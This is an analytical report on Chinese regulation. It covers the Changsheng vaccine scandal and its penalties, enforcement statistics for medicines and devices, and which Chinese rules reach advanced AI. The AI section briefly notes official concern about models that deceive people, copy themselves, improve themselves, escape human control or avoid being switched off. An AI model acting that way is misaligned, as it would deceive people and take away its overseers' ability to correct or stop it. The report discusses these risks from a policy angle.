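The regulator made the case public on 15 July. It said at first that none of the vaccine under inspection was on sale, according to China Daily's *Vaccine producer under investigation* (2018). A week later it said it had ordered a recall of the unused rabies vaccine from clinics. The news about the infant vaccine broke during that week, and the public was furious. DW's *China punishes vaccine maker* (2018) reports that parents from the mainland rushed to clinics in Hong Kong and that Premier Li Keqiang accused the company of violating a "moral bottom line". The Associated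 Press (2019) noted that much of the anger was about the state's slowness. By 29 July police had arrested 18 people from the company, including its chairwoman, Gao Junfang.

On 16 August the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the Communist Party, met to discuss the case. The committee demanded that China "must raise the cost of breaking the law", according to the official summary reported in the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *Xi Jinping Presides Over PBSC Meeting to Discuss Defective Vaccine Case* (2018). It removed Bi, along with the mayor of Changchun, the Jilin vice-governor in charge of drug regulation and his predecessor in that role. Another 35 officials received penalties, according to South China Morning Post's *Top officials sacked over China’s vaccine scandal*. The vice-governor had held the job for only 16 months, and the fraud was about three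 years old when he took over. He was removed because of the position he held, whether or not he had done anything wrong himself.

The penalties came on 16 October. The National Health Commission's *Vaccine maker Changsheng fined 9.1 billion yuan in safety scandal* sets them out:

- Jilin's regulator confiscated 1.89 billion yuan of income, imposed a fine of 7.21 billion and revoked the company's production licence.
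- The national regulator withdrew its approval of the rabies vaccine and added a fine of 12.03 million yuan.
- Fourteen executives, Gao among them, received lifetime bans from the drug industry.
- The securities regulator fined the parent company 600,000 yuan, the most that the Securities Law allowed.

The last of these was trivial, because that law had a fixed ceiling, much like the one on ministries' AI rules.

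The drug regulators' fines, by contrast, depended on the value of the product. Taylor points out that officials multiplied that value by three both times, the most the old drug law allowed for substandard medicines. The first fine was based on half a batch of a cheap vaccine, at about 3.40 yuan a dose, and the second on four and a half years of rabies vaccine, worth about 2.4 billion yuan. Political pressure probably changed how far back investigators looked and how much they tried to prove, which made the fine some 2,800 times larger, but it does not seem to have changed the formula.

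### What it takes to deter

Suppose a company treats cheating purely as a business decision. It will refrain if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is larger than the gain:

*probability of detection × penalty > gain*

The lowest probability of detection that deters cheating is therefore the gain divided by the penalty. Taylor puts the group's 2017 net profit at 566 million yuan. That is an upper bound on what a year of cheating could have earned, since the company would have made some of the money honestly.

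| Penalty | Amount in yuan | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Infant vaccine, first case | 3.4 million | Above 100%, so it cannot deter |
| Full penalty of October 2018 | 9.1 billion | About 6% |
| What the company was worth when trading stopped | 3.2 billion | About 18% |

The first penalty cost the group about two days' profit. Even if regulators had been certain to catch every breach, a penalty that size would have been a minor business expense.

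The third row is there because a company can't pay more than it has. Market value is only a rough guide to what Changsheng could pay, since the scandal had sharply reduced its share price. Caixin put the company's total assets at about 8 billion yuan in early 2018, which would lower the threshold to 7%, but lenders and suppliers also had claims on those assets. In June 2019 a Changchun court authorised the forced collection of the whole penalty, but it was still unpaid in September. A bankruptcy lawyer told Caixin that a fine ranks behind a company's ordinary debts, and that an insolvent company may be unable to pay even those. A court declared Changsheng bankrupt in November, so the state may have collected very little.

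The calculation compares one year's gain with a penalty for four and a half years of cheating, which makes the thresholds too low. If profits had been as high in every one of those years and had come entirely from cheating, the threshold would be 28% for the full penalty and 80% for the collectable part. But the calculation also counts all profits as gains from cheating, when surely only part of them were, and this makes the thresholds too high. If cheating earned a little over a fifth of the profits, the two errors cancel out and the figures in the table are about right.

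Nobody knows the real probability of detection. Changsheng went undetected for about four and a half years. That one record is consistent with either an 18% or a 6% chance of getting caught each year, since a company would go undetected that long about four times in ten at 18% and about three times in four at 6%.

The fine went unpaid, but the people in charge still suffered heavily. Gao and her son owned about 36% of the parent company, which the Shenzhen exchange delisted on 27 November 2019. The parent company's staff fell from 993 to 13 over that year, according to its annual report (Changsheng Bio-technology, *2019年度报告*, 2020). Bankruptcy would hurt managers much less in a company where they own few shares, which is a good argument for punishing managers personally.

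### The two laws of 2019

The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the *Vaccine Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) by 170 votes to none, with one abstention. It was China's first law specifically on vaccines. Until then, the rules were scattered across the drug law, the infectious disease law and several regulations, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2019). Two months later, the committee thoroughly revised the Drug Administration Law, which covers all medicines.

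| Event | Date | Months after 15 July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee of the Politburo meets | 16 August 2018 | 1 |
| Regulators punish Changsheng | 16 October 2018 | 3 |
| Legislature adopts the vaccine law | 29 June 2019 | 11½ |
| Legislature adopts the revised drug law | 26 August 2019 | 13 |
| Both laws enter into force | 1 December 2019 | 16½ |

The vaccine law was not in the legislature's five-year plan, according to NPC Observer's *Vaccine Administration Law*. Revision of the drug law had been in three successive plans, the first beginning in 2008, according to NPC Observer's *Drug Administration Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The State Council's explanation of the 2018 draft gives the Changsheng case as the reason for moving fast, and says that penalties for breaking the law had been too light. The scandal therefore pushed through some reforms that officials had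 wanted for a decade.

The fine for substandard vaccine is 10 to 30 times its value, and for counterfeit vaccine 15 to 50 times, according to China Daily's English text of the *Vaccine Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). For other medicines the ranges are 10 to 20 and 15 to 30 times, according to China Daily's *Drug Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). Faking production records is now an offence that carries the same fines as counterfeiting. In 2018 the regulator had to show that the false dates and the blending made the vaccine "inferior" before it could base a fine on the vaccine's value.

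**Personal liability.** If a vaccine maker fakes records, its responsible managers lose the income they received from the company during that period and pay a fine of up to ten times that amount. They also face a lifetime ban from the industry and 5 to 15 days in detention, with no criminal trial required.

Victims can claim punitive damages on top of their actual losses. Under the drug law, they can claim an extra ten times the price or three times the loss, with a minimum of 1,000 yuan. The vaccine law allows punitive damages where a maker knowingly sold a faulty vaccine and someone died or was seriously harmed, but it sets no amount. Caixin found no reported injuries or deaths from Changsheng's products, so this provision would probably have had little effect in the case that prompted it.

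The law requires every vaccine maker to run an electronic system that tracks its products, and to keep sales records for at least five years after a vaccine expires. Such a system should have allowed officials to find the second half of the weak infant batch in 2017. The law also creates professional inspectors at national and provincial level, and requires provincial regulators to station some of them inside vaccine companies. The regulator had already tried such postings in 2007.

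The drug law lets higher authorities summon the head of a local government that neglects drug safety and put the meeting on that government's record. It also forbids local governments from using inspections or approvals to keep out medicines from other provinces.

The revised drug law also loosened some controls. It abolished the separate GMP certificate and made the same standards a condition of the production licence. Losing the certificate mattered little, because provinces had once issued it very freely.

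### How much of it the laws made permanent

Changsheng's punishment came from political escalation. The market test of October 2017 led to a token fine, and the tip-off in July 2018 led to an inspection. The arrests, the dismissals and the investigation into four and a half years of production came after the public found out. Routine inspection played no part, and a company whose fraud never reached the news could reasonably have expected the same treatment Changsheng received in 2017.

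In the system's defense, the two laws partly turned a one-off reaction into standing rules. An inspector who finds faked vaccine records today can start from a fine of 15 times the product's value, without needing a scandal to justify it.

But the old law had already allowed the 9.1 billion yuan penalty. Officials used its maximum multiplier both times, so a lack of legal power can't explain why they did so little in 2017. The new multipliers would not have changed much either. Thirty times the value of the infant vaccine is less than 26 million yuan, under 5% of the group's 2017 profit. For the rabies vaccine, even the lowest fine for faked records would have been about 36 billion yuan, more than ten times what the company was worth. Higher multipliers matter mostly in cases in between, where the fine hurts but the company can pay it.

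The personal penalties and the threat to the licence matter more, because managers can't escape them through bankruptcy. But even these deter only if somebody finds the breach. The vaccine law helps by promising substantial rewards to employees who report serious offences at their own company, and by letting them go over the head of a regulator who ignores them. That is a big improvement on the threats Gao Chun faced before 2004. However, the same law has the national authorities announce major vaccine safety problems and bans anyone else from releasing such information without permission. Journalists exposed the gelatine capsules in 2012, and under this law a reporter with a similar story about a vaccine would take a bigger risk.

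Resident inspectors could raise the chance of detection more steadily than either, if they can spot false records and stay independent of the factory. Changsheng falsified its laboratory records for years, and the people responsible for checking them believed them. Whether the laws have changed ordinary enforcement depends on what inspectors have done since December 2019 in cases that never made the news.

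## What do the enforcement figures for medical products show?

Most enforcement never makes the news, so the best evidence on it is the regulators' own statistics. The NMPA's statistical report on 2020, the first full year under the two laws of 2019, is unusually detailed (国家药品监督管理局, 2021). China Daily's *Drug regulators crack down on counterfeit and substandard drugs in 2019* gives the main totals for drugs in the previous year, which allows a comparison.

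| | Drugs, 2019 | Drugs, 2020 | Devices, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 77,093 | 61,697 | 26,695 |
| Total fines (yuan) | 500.7 million | 531.3 million | 615.0 million |
| Average fine per case (yuan) | 6,500 | 8,600 | 23,000 |
| Licences revoked | 121 | 91 | 5 |
| Cases passed to police and prosecutors | About 1,260 | 327 | 330 |
| Inspection visits to manufacturers | 22,342 | 19,900 | 42,500 |
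| Inspection visits to sellers (for devices, also hospitals and other users) | 973,394 | 3.04 million | 2.59 million |

The averages are simple divisions, and the 2019 figure for cases passed to the police is calculated from the 74% fall that the NMPA reported for 2020. The 2020 report contains at least one error. A table of drug offences puts the fines for using fake or substandard drugs at 1.1 billion yuan, twice the total for all drug cases, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. If the larger figure were right, the average drug fine would be about 21,000 yuan (US$3,000), which is still small.

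### Mostly pharmacies and clinics

The average fine is low because most offenders are small. In 2020 pharmacies and wholesalers accounted for 72% of drug cases, clinics and hospitals for 22%, and manufacturers for 1.5%. The goods were worth less than 100,000 yuan in 99.5% of the cases and more than 10 million yuan in only eight cases. Officials settled 40% of the cases under a simplified procedure, with an average fine of 370 yuan, compared with 14,100 yuan in the other cases.

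Only 12% of the drug cases in 2020 concerned making, selling or using fake or substandard drugs. The rest must have concerned other matters, such as licences, storage or record-keeping. China Daily's *Supervision ensures medical products safe* (2023) gives a different impression, describing the 153,600 cases that regulators handled in 2022 as cases of unauthorised devices and of fake drugs and cosmetics. Unless enforcement changed drastically between 2020 and 2022, most of those cases concerned more routine violations.

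The average drug fine rose by a third between 2019 and 2020, while the number of cases fell by a fifth. The higher penalties in the new drug law may have contributed to the rise, but the average would also have risen if officials had dropped some of the most trivial cases.

Regulators can reach every shop. They made more than five visits per pharmacy in 2020, and four-fifths of drug cases came from routine supervision and special inspections, while complaints produced less than 4%. This is a lot of enforcement capacity, but of a kind that suits an industry with hundreds of thousands of small sellers.

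### What happens to manufacturers

The worst failures in the history of Chinese drug regulation happened in factories, which take more skill to inspect than pharmacies or wholesalers. At the end of 2020, the NMPA counted 842 people qualified to inspect drug plants against Good Manufacturing Practice, for 7,690 licensed manufacturers. It counted 11,925 people qualified to inspect pharmacies and wholesalers.

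The 842 inspectors took part in full inspections 2,876 times during the year, counting each person separately. Regulators reported 19,900 visits to drug manufacturers, so even if every full inspection had needed only one person, at least 85% of the visits must have been less thorough. Such visits can find a dirty room or an expired certificate, but they are unlikely to find a second set of production records like Changsheng's.

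The visits did find breaches at manufacturers about 2,500 times, but regulators opened only 284 cases as a result. 国家药品监督管理局 also has figures on what followed when a case concerned the medicine itself:

| Drug offences in 2020 | Cases | Licences revoked | Passed to police and prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake drugs | 951 | 35 | 157 |
| Substandard drugs | 6,410 | 3 | 11 |

A fake drug typically has the wrong ingredients or none, while a substandard one is a real medicine that doesn't meet the official standard. Makers of fake drugs are often unlicensed criminals, whereas a licensed company's bad batch usually counts as substandard, as Changsheng's rabies vaccine did. Regulators treat the two differently. Officials passed about one fake-drug case in six to the police, while the 607 cases of manufacturing substandard drugs led to one revoked licence.

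The fines in those 607 cases came to 129 million yuan, on goods worth 300 million. At the new drug law's minimum of 10 times the value, the total should have been at least 3 billion yuan. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- Many of the breaches probably happened before December 2019, when the old, lower scale applied.
- A very large case can count towards the value of the goods before officials have set a fine.
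- The new law has a lighter penalty of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for prepared herbs that miss the standard but remain safe and effective. The average fine for making a substandard drug was 213,000 yuan, which falls within that range.

Some of the leniency may have been lawful and sensible. But weak detection can't explain the low fines, because the regulators had found these breaches and had the power to punish them.

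The state can also fine drug companies heavily under competition law. Wu (2024), in *Drugmakers Were Handed Over 80% of China's Anti-Monopoly Fines in 2023*, reports that the competition regulator fined them about 1.8 billion yuan in 2023, more than three times the total fines in all drug cases in 2020. Competition fines are a percentage of a company's annual sales, which are usually worth far more than the goods in a drug case.

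*中国药品监管40年变迁与思考* (宋, 李 and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 years of Chinese drug regulation, lists the NMPA's staff, resources and organisation among the remaining problems. It recommends more reviewers, oversight that crosses provincial borders, and more transparency. The lead author works for an association of innovative drug companies, which would benefit from faster reviews but has less obvious reason to ask for stricter oversight across provinces.

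### More cases, or more policing?

Officials usually present a rising number of cases as a success. Xinhua's *Chinese drug regulators launch safety crackdown* (2023) reports that there were 153,600 drug, device and cosmetics cases in 2022, 17.65% more than the year before, and that this deterred lawbreakers. There were about 101,000 cases in 2019, 103,000 in 2020 and 131,000 in 2021, though regulators may not have counted them the same way each year. A rise of 50% in three years could mean more crime, more policing or better record-keeping.

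Provincial figures suggest that case counts depend mostly on how much policing is done. In 2020, device cases rose by 331% in Shanxi and by 436% in Guangxi, while drug cases fell by 54% in Hubei, where the Covid-19 pandemic began and officials had other work. Sellers' compliance with the law does not change that much in a year. Nationally, the number of device cases rose by 74% and the value of the goods by 252%, probably because regulators went after bad masks and other pandemic supplies. Enforcement campaigns also raise the numbers. In 2023 the NMPA launched one that was to last 18 months, so case counts from 2023 and 2024 are a poor baseline for ordinary years.

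The number of inspections is also a poor measure of results. Visits to drug retailers tripled between 2019 and 2020, yet drug cases fell. Either shops' compliance improved sharply within a few months or many of the extra visits were very brief.

Differences between provinces are also hard to interpret. Shandong had 9,050 drug cases in 2020, while Shanghai had 241 and Beijing 246. Shanghai has fewer people and shops than Shandong, but it also seems to concentrate on larger cases. The city's drug regulator (上海市药品监督管理局) reports 943 cases involving drugs, devices and cosmetics in 2025, with 110 million yuan in fines and confiscated income. That is about 117,000 yuan per case, nearly nine times the national average for 2020. Shanghai's low case count could therefore make its enforcement look lax, even though companies caught there may face heavier penalties.

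Reports of side effects differ even more between provinces. Zhejiang reported 520 deaths with a suspected link to a medicine in 2020. Henan, which has far more people, reported six, and Anhui reported none. Zhejiang's medicines can't be that much deadlier, so hospitals elsewhere must miss or not report most such deaths. Nationally, hospitals and clinics filed 85% of all reports and manufacturers 4%. A regulator that doesn't hear about deaths will discover a bad medicine late, as happened in 2006.

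The number of fake and substandard drug cases fell clearly in 2025, as did the value of the goods involved, but the share of samples that failed the national quality tests rose from 0.57% to 0.77%. These figures come from the NMPA's latest annual data, as reported in *去年全国减少药店约2.7万家* (吴, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai. The article treats the fall in cases as a good sign for enforcement. Given the worse test results, the fall could equally mean that officials pursued fewer of the cases that existed.

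### What a 99% pass rate means

Chinese regulators buy or collect medicines every year and test them in state laboratories. More than 99% pass, but the pass rate depends heavily on what regulators choose to test.

| Samples | Batches tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, national programme, 2020 | 18,200 | 0.57% |
| Drugs, provincial programmes, 2020 | 193,800 | 0.56% |
| Imported drugs, tested on arrival, 2020 | 6,935 | 2.41% |
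| Drugs, Guangdong, 2024 | 15,557 | 0.36% |
| Drugs, Chongqing, 2025 | 6,453 | 0.20% |
| Medical devices, provincial programmes, 2020 | 21,971 | 8.45% |
| Medium-risk devices alone | 17,665 | 10.04% |
| High-risk devices alone | 3,719 | 1.48% |

Devices failed 15 times as often as drugs in 2020. Part of the reason may be the surge of new mask makers that year, since surgical masks are medium-risk devices. High-risk devices, which need the NMPA's approval, failed much less often than medium-risk ones, which provinces approve. This fits the idea that strict approval improves products, but high-risk devices also tend to come from larger and more experienced companies.

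Among drugs, prepared herbs had the highest failure rate, at 1.97% in 2020 and 2.68% in 2025. Biological products, which include vaccines, had no failures in either year. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests can't catch every kind of fraud. For example, the state laboratory had found nothing wrong with the rabies vaccine that Changsheng sold.

The yearly figures need the same caution. Fineline Info & Tech's *NMPA’s 2022 Drug Supervision Report* gives a national failure rate of 0.43% for 2021 and 0.63% for 2022. If the programme tested about 20,000 batches a year, failures rose from about 114 in 2024 to 154 in 2025, which is more than chance alone would normally produce. But officials test a different mix of drugs each year, and a few more batches of herbs could account for much of the change. Coverage is also limited. Fineline Info & Tech's *National Drug Sampling Inspection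 Report Reveals High Compliance Rates in 2023* says the 2023 programme tested 132 types of drug from 1,114 manufacturers. Nearly 8,000 companies held production licences at the time.

A further problem with provincial results is that provinces test their own companies. 广东省药品监督管理局's *2023年广东省药品监督抽检年报* (2024) says that the Guangdong regulator's plan for 2023 required at least half of the samples to come from companies in the province. In 2024 the regulator aimed its tests at known risks, public complaints and products that had failed the year before, according to 广东省药品监督管理局's *2024年广东省药品监督抽检年报* (2025). Such targeting should raise the failure rate, but Guangdong's was well below the national rate, perhaps because its industry is better than average. In Chongqing, 重庆市药品监督管理局's *2025年重庆市药品监督抽检年报* records no failures among 2,642 batches of chemical drugs. These results would be more convincing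 if a laboratory from another province had done the testing.

### Outside checks

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses whether a country's regulator is good enough to oversee vaccines that UN agencies might buy. China's regulator passed in 2011, 2014 and 2022, most recently at level 3 of 4 on the WHO's scale, meaning a stable and well-functioning system. The NMPA now runs an internal quality system for vaccine regulation and factory inspection, designed to meet the requirements of the WHO and an international network of drug inspectorates, according to CCFDIE's *NMPA holds meeting to review QMS in vaccine regulation, pharmaceutical manufacturing inspection* (2025). The NMPA's own commissioner declared the system effective at its annual review.

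The WHO's approval is evidence of capacity, because its assessors examine laws, staff, laboratories and procedures and do not rely on the NMPA's case statistics. But it is weak evidence about whether companies comply. The WHO passed China's regulator in 2014, the year Changsheng began blending its vaccine and faking the records, so a regulator can meet the WHO's criteria and still be deceived by a manufacturer.

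Inspectors from the US FDA visit individual Chinese plants, so their findings are more direct evidence of how well plants follow safety rules. But they inspect only plants that supply the American market, which are probably better than average. Even at these plants, the FDA and the Chinese regulator have both missed serious problems. In 2008 American patients died after receiving contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with Chinese ingredients. The FDA counted 81 deaths possibly linked to it. Neither regulator had inspected the plant in Changzhou that supplied the active ingredient, and the standard tests of the time could not detect the contaminant.

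Ten years later, laboratories found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, from Zhejiang Huahai, a large Chinese exporter. A change in the production process had introduced the impurity. FDA inspectors had visited the plant in 2017 but did not find it. The FDA blocked imports from the plant within months of learning about the impurity.

In May 2025 the FDA said it would carry out more unannounced inspections abroad. It said it had found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at American ones, even though foreign companies usually knew when the inspectors were coming. That comparison covers all foreign plants, including those in India, the other main supplier of generics, so it doesn't measure China's record separately. But it does make it harder to believe that pass rates above 99% reflect how well the factories are run, because laboratory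 tests check only the batch, and a badly run factory can still make a good one.

### Cheap generics

The biggest recent dispute about Chinese medicines concerned drugs that had passed all the official checks. The state buys many generics for public hospitals through national tenders, in which companies compete to offer the lowest price. In the December 2024 round, one winning bid for aspirin was about 0.03 yuan a tablet (less than half a US cent), and many people doubted that anyone could make a good medicine at that price. In January 2025 a senior surgeon in Shanghai complained publicly about anaesthetics that did not put patients to sleep and blood pressure pills that did not lower blood pressure.

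Soon afterwards, readers of the NMPA's website noticed that generics from different companies had identical trial results, down to the decimals. Two separate trials would almost never produce the same numbers, so the readers suspected fraud. The NMPA's review centre replied on 24 January that its staff had made editing errors when they published the trial summaries in 2019 and 2021, and it apologised and corrected them. The health insurance authority, which runs the tenders, sent officials to Shanghai and later said that most of the complaints there were based on hearsay and personal impressions.

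The regulator's explanation is quite plausible, because copying the wrong table into a web page is an easy mistake. But outsiders can't check it without the original trial data. The regulator had the capacity to settle the question by publishing those data or paying for an independent comparison of the disputed drugs with the originals.

The sampling results also don't settle the surgeon's complaint that some drugs did not work well enough in patients, because the laboratories check whether a tablet meets its written standard. Guangdong aimed in 2023 to test every drug made in the province that had won a national tender, and few chemical drugs fail such tests anywhere in China. Answering the complaint would mean comparing how patients do on the generic and on the original, and the main evidence for that is the companies' own trials. The same limit left doubt about the re-testing of old generics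 that began in 2016, which showed that a company could make an equivalent product once but relied on routine inspection to check later batches.

### AI as a medical device

China's drug and device regulator, the NMPA, already regulates AI software that reads scans or advises doctors on a diagnosis. This software counts as a medical device, so the developer needs approval before selling it. In January 2020 the NMPA approved the first high-risk AI product, a Keya Medical program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Guidelines from 2021 class AI software as high-risk if it helps doctors make decisions and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine.

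The 2022 guidelines set out what developers should submit, including the source of their training data and the algorithm's test results. A developer that changes the algorithm needs a new approval. Inspectors have also begun to adapt. *2024年法治政府建设情况报告*, an annual report by Beijing's drug regulator (北京市药品监督管理局), lists a guide for inspecting quality control at companies that make AI medical devices.

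This works because each product has a narrow purpose. Reviewers can check how often a program finds tumours that specialists agree are there, and reject it if the rate is too low. A general-purpose model has too many uses to be judged by a single test like that.

The fine for selling an unregistered device also suits physical goods better than software. Under the State Council's device regulation of 2021, it is 15 to 30 times the value of the goods, or 50,000 to 150,000 yuan if they are worth less than 10,000 yuan. A company that gives its diagnostic app away might therefore face a fine of at most 150,000 yuan (about US$21,000), however many patients used it. Regulators can also confiscate income and close a business, and these powers may be more useful than fines against software companies.

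It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. China's National Medical Products Administration (国家药品监督管理局) counts 2,407 device cases in 2020 that involved licences and registrations, but it doesn't list software cases separately or give the number of device recalls. It reports that regulators withdrew one device approval that year, when nearly 69,000 devices were registered with the provinces alone. Few people would notice a faulty diagnostic program, because a tumour it missed would look like an ordinary mistake by a doctor, whereas a bad vaccine can make hundreds of people ill in the same week.

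A product's intended use determines whether the device rules apply. A chatbot that answers questions about symptoms but does not claim to diagnose can stay outside them and reach the public through the CAC's filing system, without a clinical trial of its medical advice.

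## Which Chinese rules reach advanced AI?

The filing duty for public chatbots comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Like this one, most of China's binding AI rules apply to a service once the public can use it. Few apply to the underlying model, and fewer still address dangerous abilities in frontier models, such as hacking or explaining how to make weapons.

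### Services open to the public

Under the Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, a provider must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' personal information and keep banned content out of the answers. Banned content includes calls to subvert the state, pornography and harmful false information. A provider that finds such content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials count nearly every general chatbot as such a service.

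If existing statutes don't cover a breach, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. For a company that depends on its chatbot for income, suspension is worse than any fine a ministry could set by itself.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the security assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and was developed by TC260 from its 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which gives a good idea of the current test. Under the 2024 document, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The document lists 31 risks, most of them political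 content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, and none of them is help with weapons or hacking. A separate passage urged providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these.

The standard is only a recommendation, but officials expect companies to meet it when they file, so a company that ignores it may never launch its product.

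The labelling measures of September 2025 require providers to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about AI-generated content. A user can ask the provider for a version without the visible label, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The technical standard for the labels, GB 45438-2025, is compulsory. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

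Companion chatbots have had their own rules since 15 July 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, compares the final text with the December 2025 draft. The CAC and four other agencies narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. They banned virtual partners and family members for minors and required parental consent for users under 14.

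Officials also dropped a requirement from the companion rules that a human take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. The provider must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Officials had softened the 2023 draft rules on generative AI in the same way. The companion rules are also departmental measures, so their own penalties are light.

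### Duties that start before launch

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these and applies to anyone who runs a network, so it covers every AI company. An amendment in force since January 2026 raised the top fine to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for failures with especially serious consequences. The law also bans supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks. That wording fits a hacking kit much better than a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

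The law's new article on AI binds the government more than developers. *AI Safety in China* points out that the legislature put the article in the chapter on support and promotion, where it commits the state to funding research, improving ethics rules and monitoring risks.

The ethics review measures go furthest into research. MIIT and nine other agencies issued them in early April 2026, with immediate effect. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full translation, compares the result to the continuing supervision of medicines and medical research. The measures apply to research and development that may pose risks to, among other things, life and health or public order. A review goes as follows:

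1. The project's leader submits a plan with the data sources, the algorithm, the expected uses, a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. The organisation's own ethics committee, with at least five members present, decides within 30 days whether to approve the project, demand changes or refuse. Among other things, it checks whether users can control the system and intervene in it.
3. The committee looks at the project again at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

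Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the government organises: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. The last could cover some AI agents. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous needs this review only if it fits one of the three descriptions.

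The comparison with medicines is generous, because a drug company doesn't approve its own drugs, while an AI developer sets up and pays for the committee that makes the first decision. The measures do require that the committee be able to work independently. A developer without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre instead, and local officials may also give the second review to such a centre, as long as the same centre doesn't do both reviews for one project. Under Article 26, the experts may not need to carry out the second review if the system already goes through a filing that covers ethical requirements. A frontier developer with a public chatbot could therefore replace a review of its research with a test made up mostly of questions about content.

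The measures refer to existing laws for penalties. The most relevant is the law on scientific and technological progress, under which officials can stop a project, reclaim public money, confiscate illegal income and bar the offender from state-funded research. These penalties would hurt a university far more than a private company that pays for its own training runs.

### Guidance on the worst dangers

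TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework every September, and it contains most of the official Chinese thinking on catastrophic risk. The 2024 and 2025 versions already listed the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knowledge and the possibility of AI escaping human control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 added more than 30 measures for the stages from research to use, including kill switches and the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. It was a technical document with no legal force.

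Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, with research bodies and companies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, that models have begun to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology could develop beyond human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles concerns preventing loss of control, and it has appendices on grading risks and managing the risks of agents.

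None of this obliges a company to do anything. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, described the framework in a television interview as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies against, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He may well be right, because Chinese guidance often turns into firmer rules. TC260-003 began as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect 20 months later. Drug factory certification was also voluntary until Zheng Xiaoyu made it compulsory. But the parts that became standards for AI were about content, which companies already knew how to filter. A kill switch is also fairly easy to specify, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a model would try to avoid being switched off. A CAC official admits that routine testing of safety guardrails still has to be built up (see 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

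The next standards will most likely cover agents. In spring 2026, after the popular agent OpenClaw prompted a series of official warnings, TC260 published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents. AI Safety in China notes that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although it also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI, which publishes AI Safety in China, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it knows the process well but also has some reason to see it as important.

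TC260 also published a guide for emergencies in September 2025. It sorts incidents into content, data and cyberattacks, grades them on four levels, and sets out when providers should suspend a service and report to the authorities. It counts an AI sharing hacking techniques as a content incident but does not cover loss of control.

| Text | In force since | Who must act | Penalty | Dangerous capabilities |
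|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of public services in China | Existing statutes, warnings, suspension | Only as banned content |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Providers, platforms, users | Existing laws | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Providers that file, in practice | None, but filing may fail | No test for them |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 2026 | All network operators | Up to 10 million yuan | Ban on supplying hacking tools |
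| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Companies, universities, institutes | Existing laws | "Controllability", as the developer's committee judges it |
| Companion measures | July 2026 | Providers of emotional companions | Existing statutes, warnings, small fines | None |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | 2025 and 2026 | Nobody | None | Weapons knowledge, cyberattack, loss of control |

Only the non-binding texts deal with all three dangers. This is partly because the CAC wrote its main binding rule in 2023, when chatbots could do much less. But the ethics review measures and the companion measures are both from 2026, and regulators could have added a duty to test for weapons knowledge or hacking skill. They either chose not to or could not agree on one.

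### What falls outside

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could use its strongest model as an in-house researcher for a year and never file it with regulators. It would only have to tell the ethics committee. This is a serious gap if TC260 is right that models are starting to improve themselves, because self-improvement would begin inside the developer.

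**Research and training.** No Chinese rule requires developers to report a large training run or to test a model when the run ends. In an article in *Science*, leading Chinese legal scholars and company experts say the exemption for research is a strength of the Chinese system because it helps innovation. The group includes the main drafters of two proposed AI laws. It also includes employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who have an interest in keeping the exemption.

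**Open-weight release.** The same article says that Chinese rules exempt the open-sourcing of models. A company that offers the public a chatbot built on an open-weight model has to file, but the company that published the weights does not have to file for publishing them. The article acknowledges possible "extreme risks" from misuse and suggests more caution with frontier models. Framework 3.0 lists forbidden ways to download and use open models, but this list also has no legal force.

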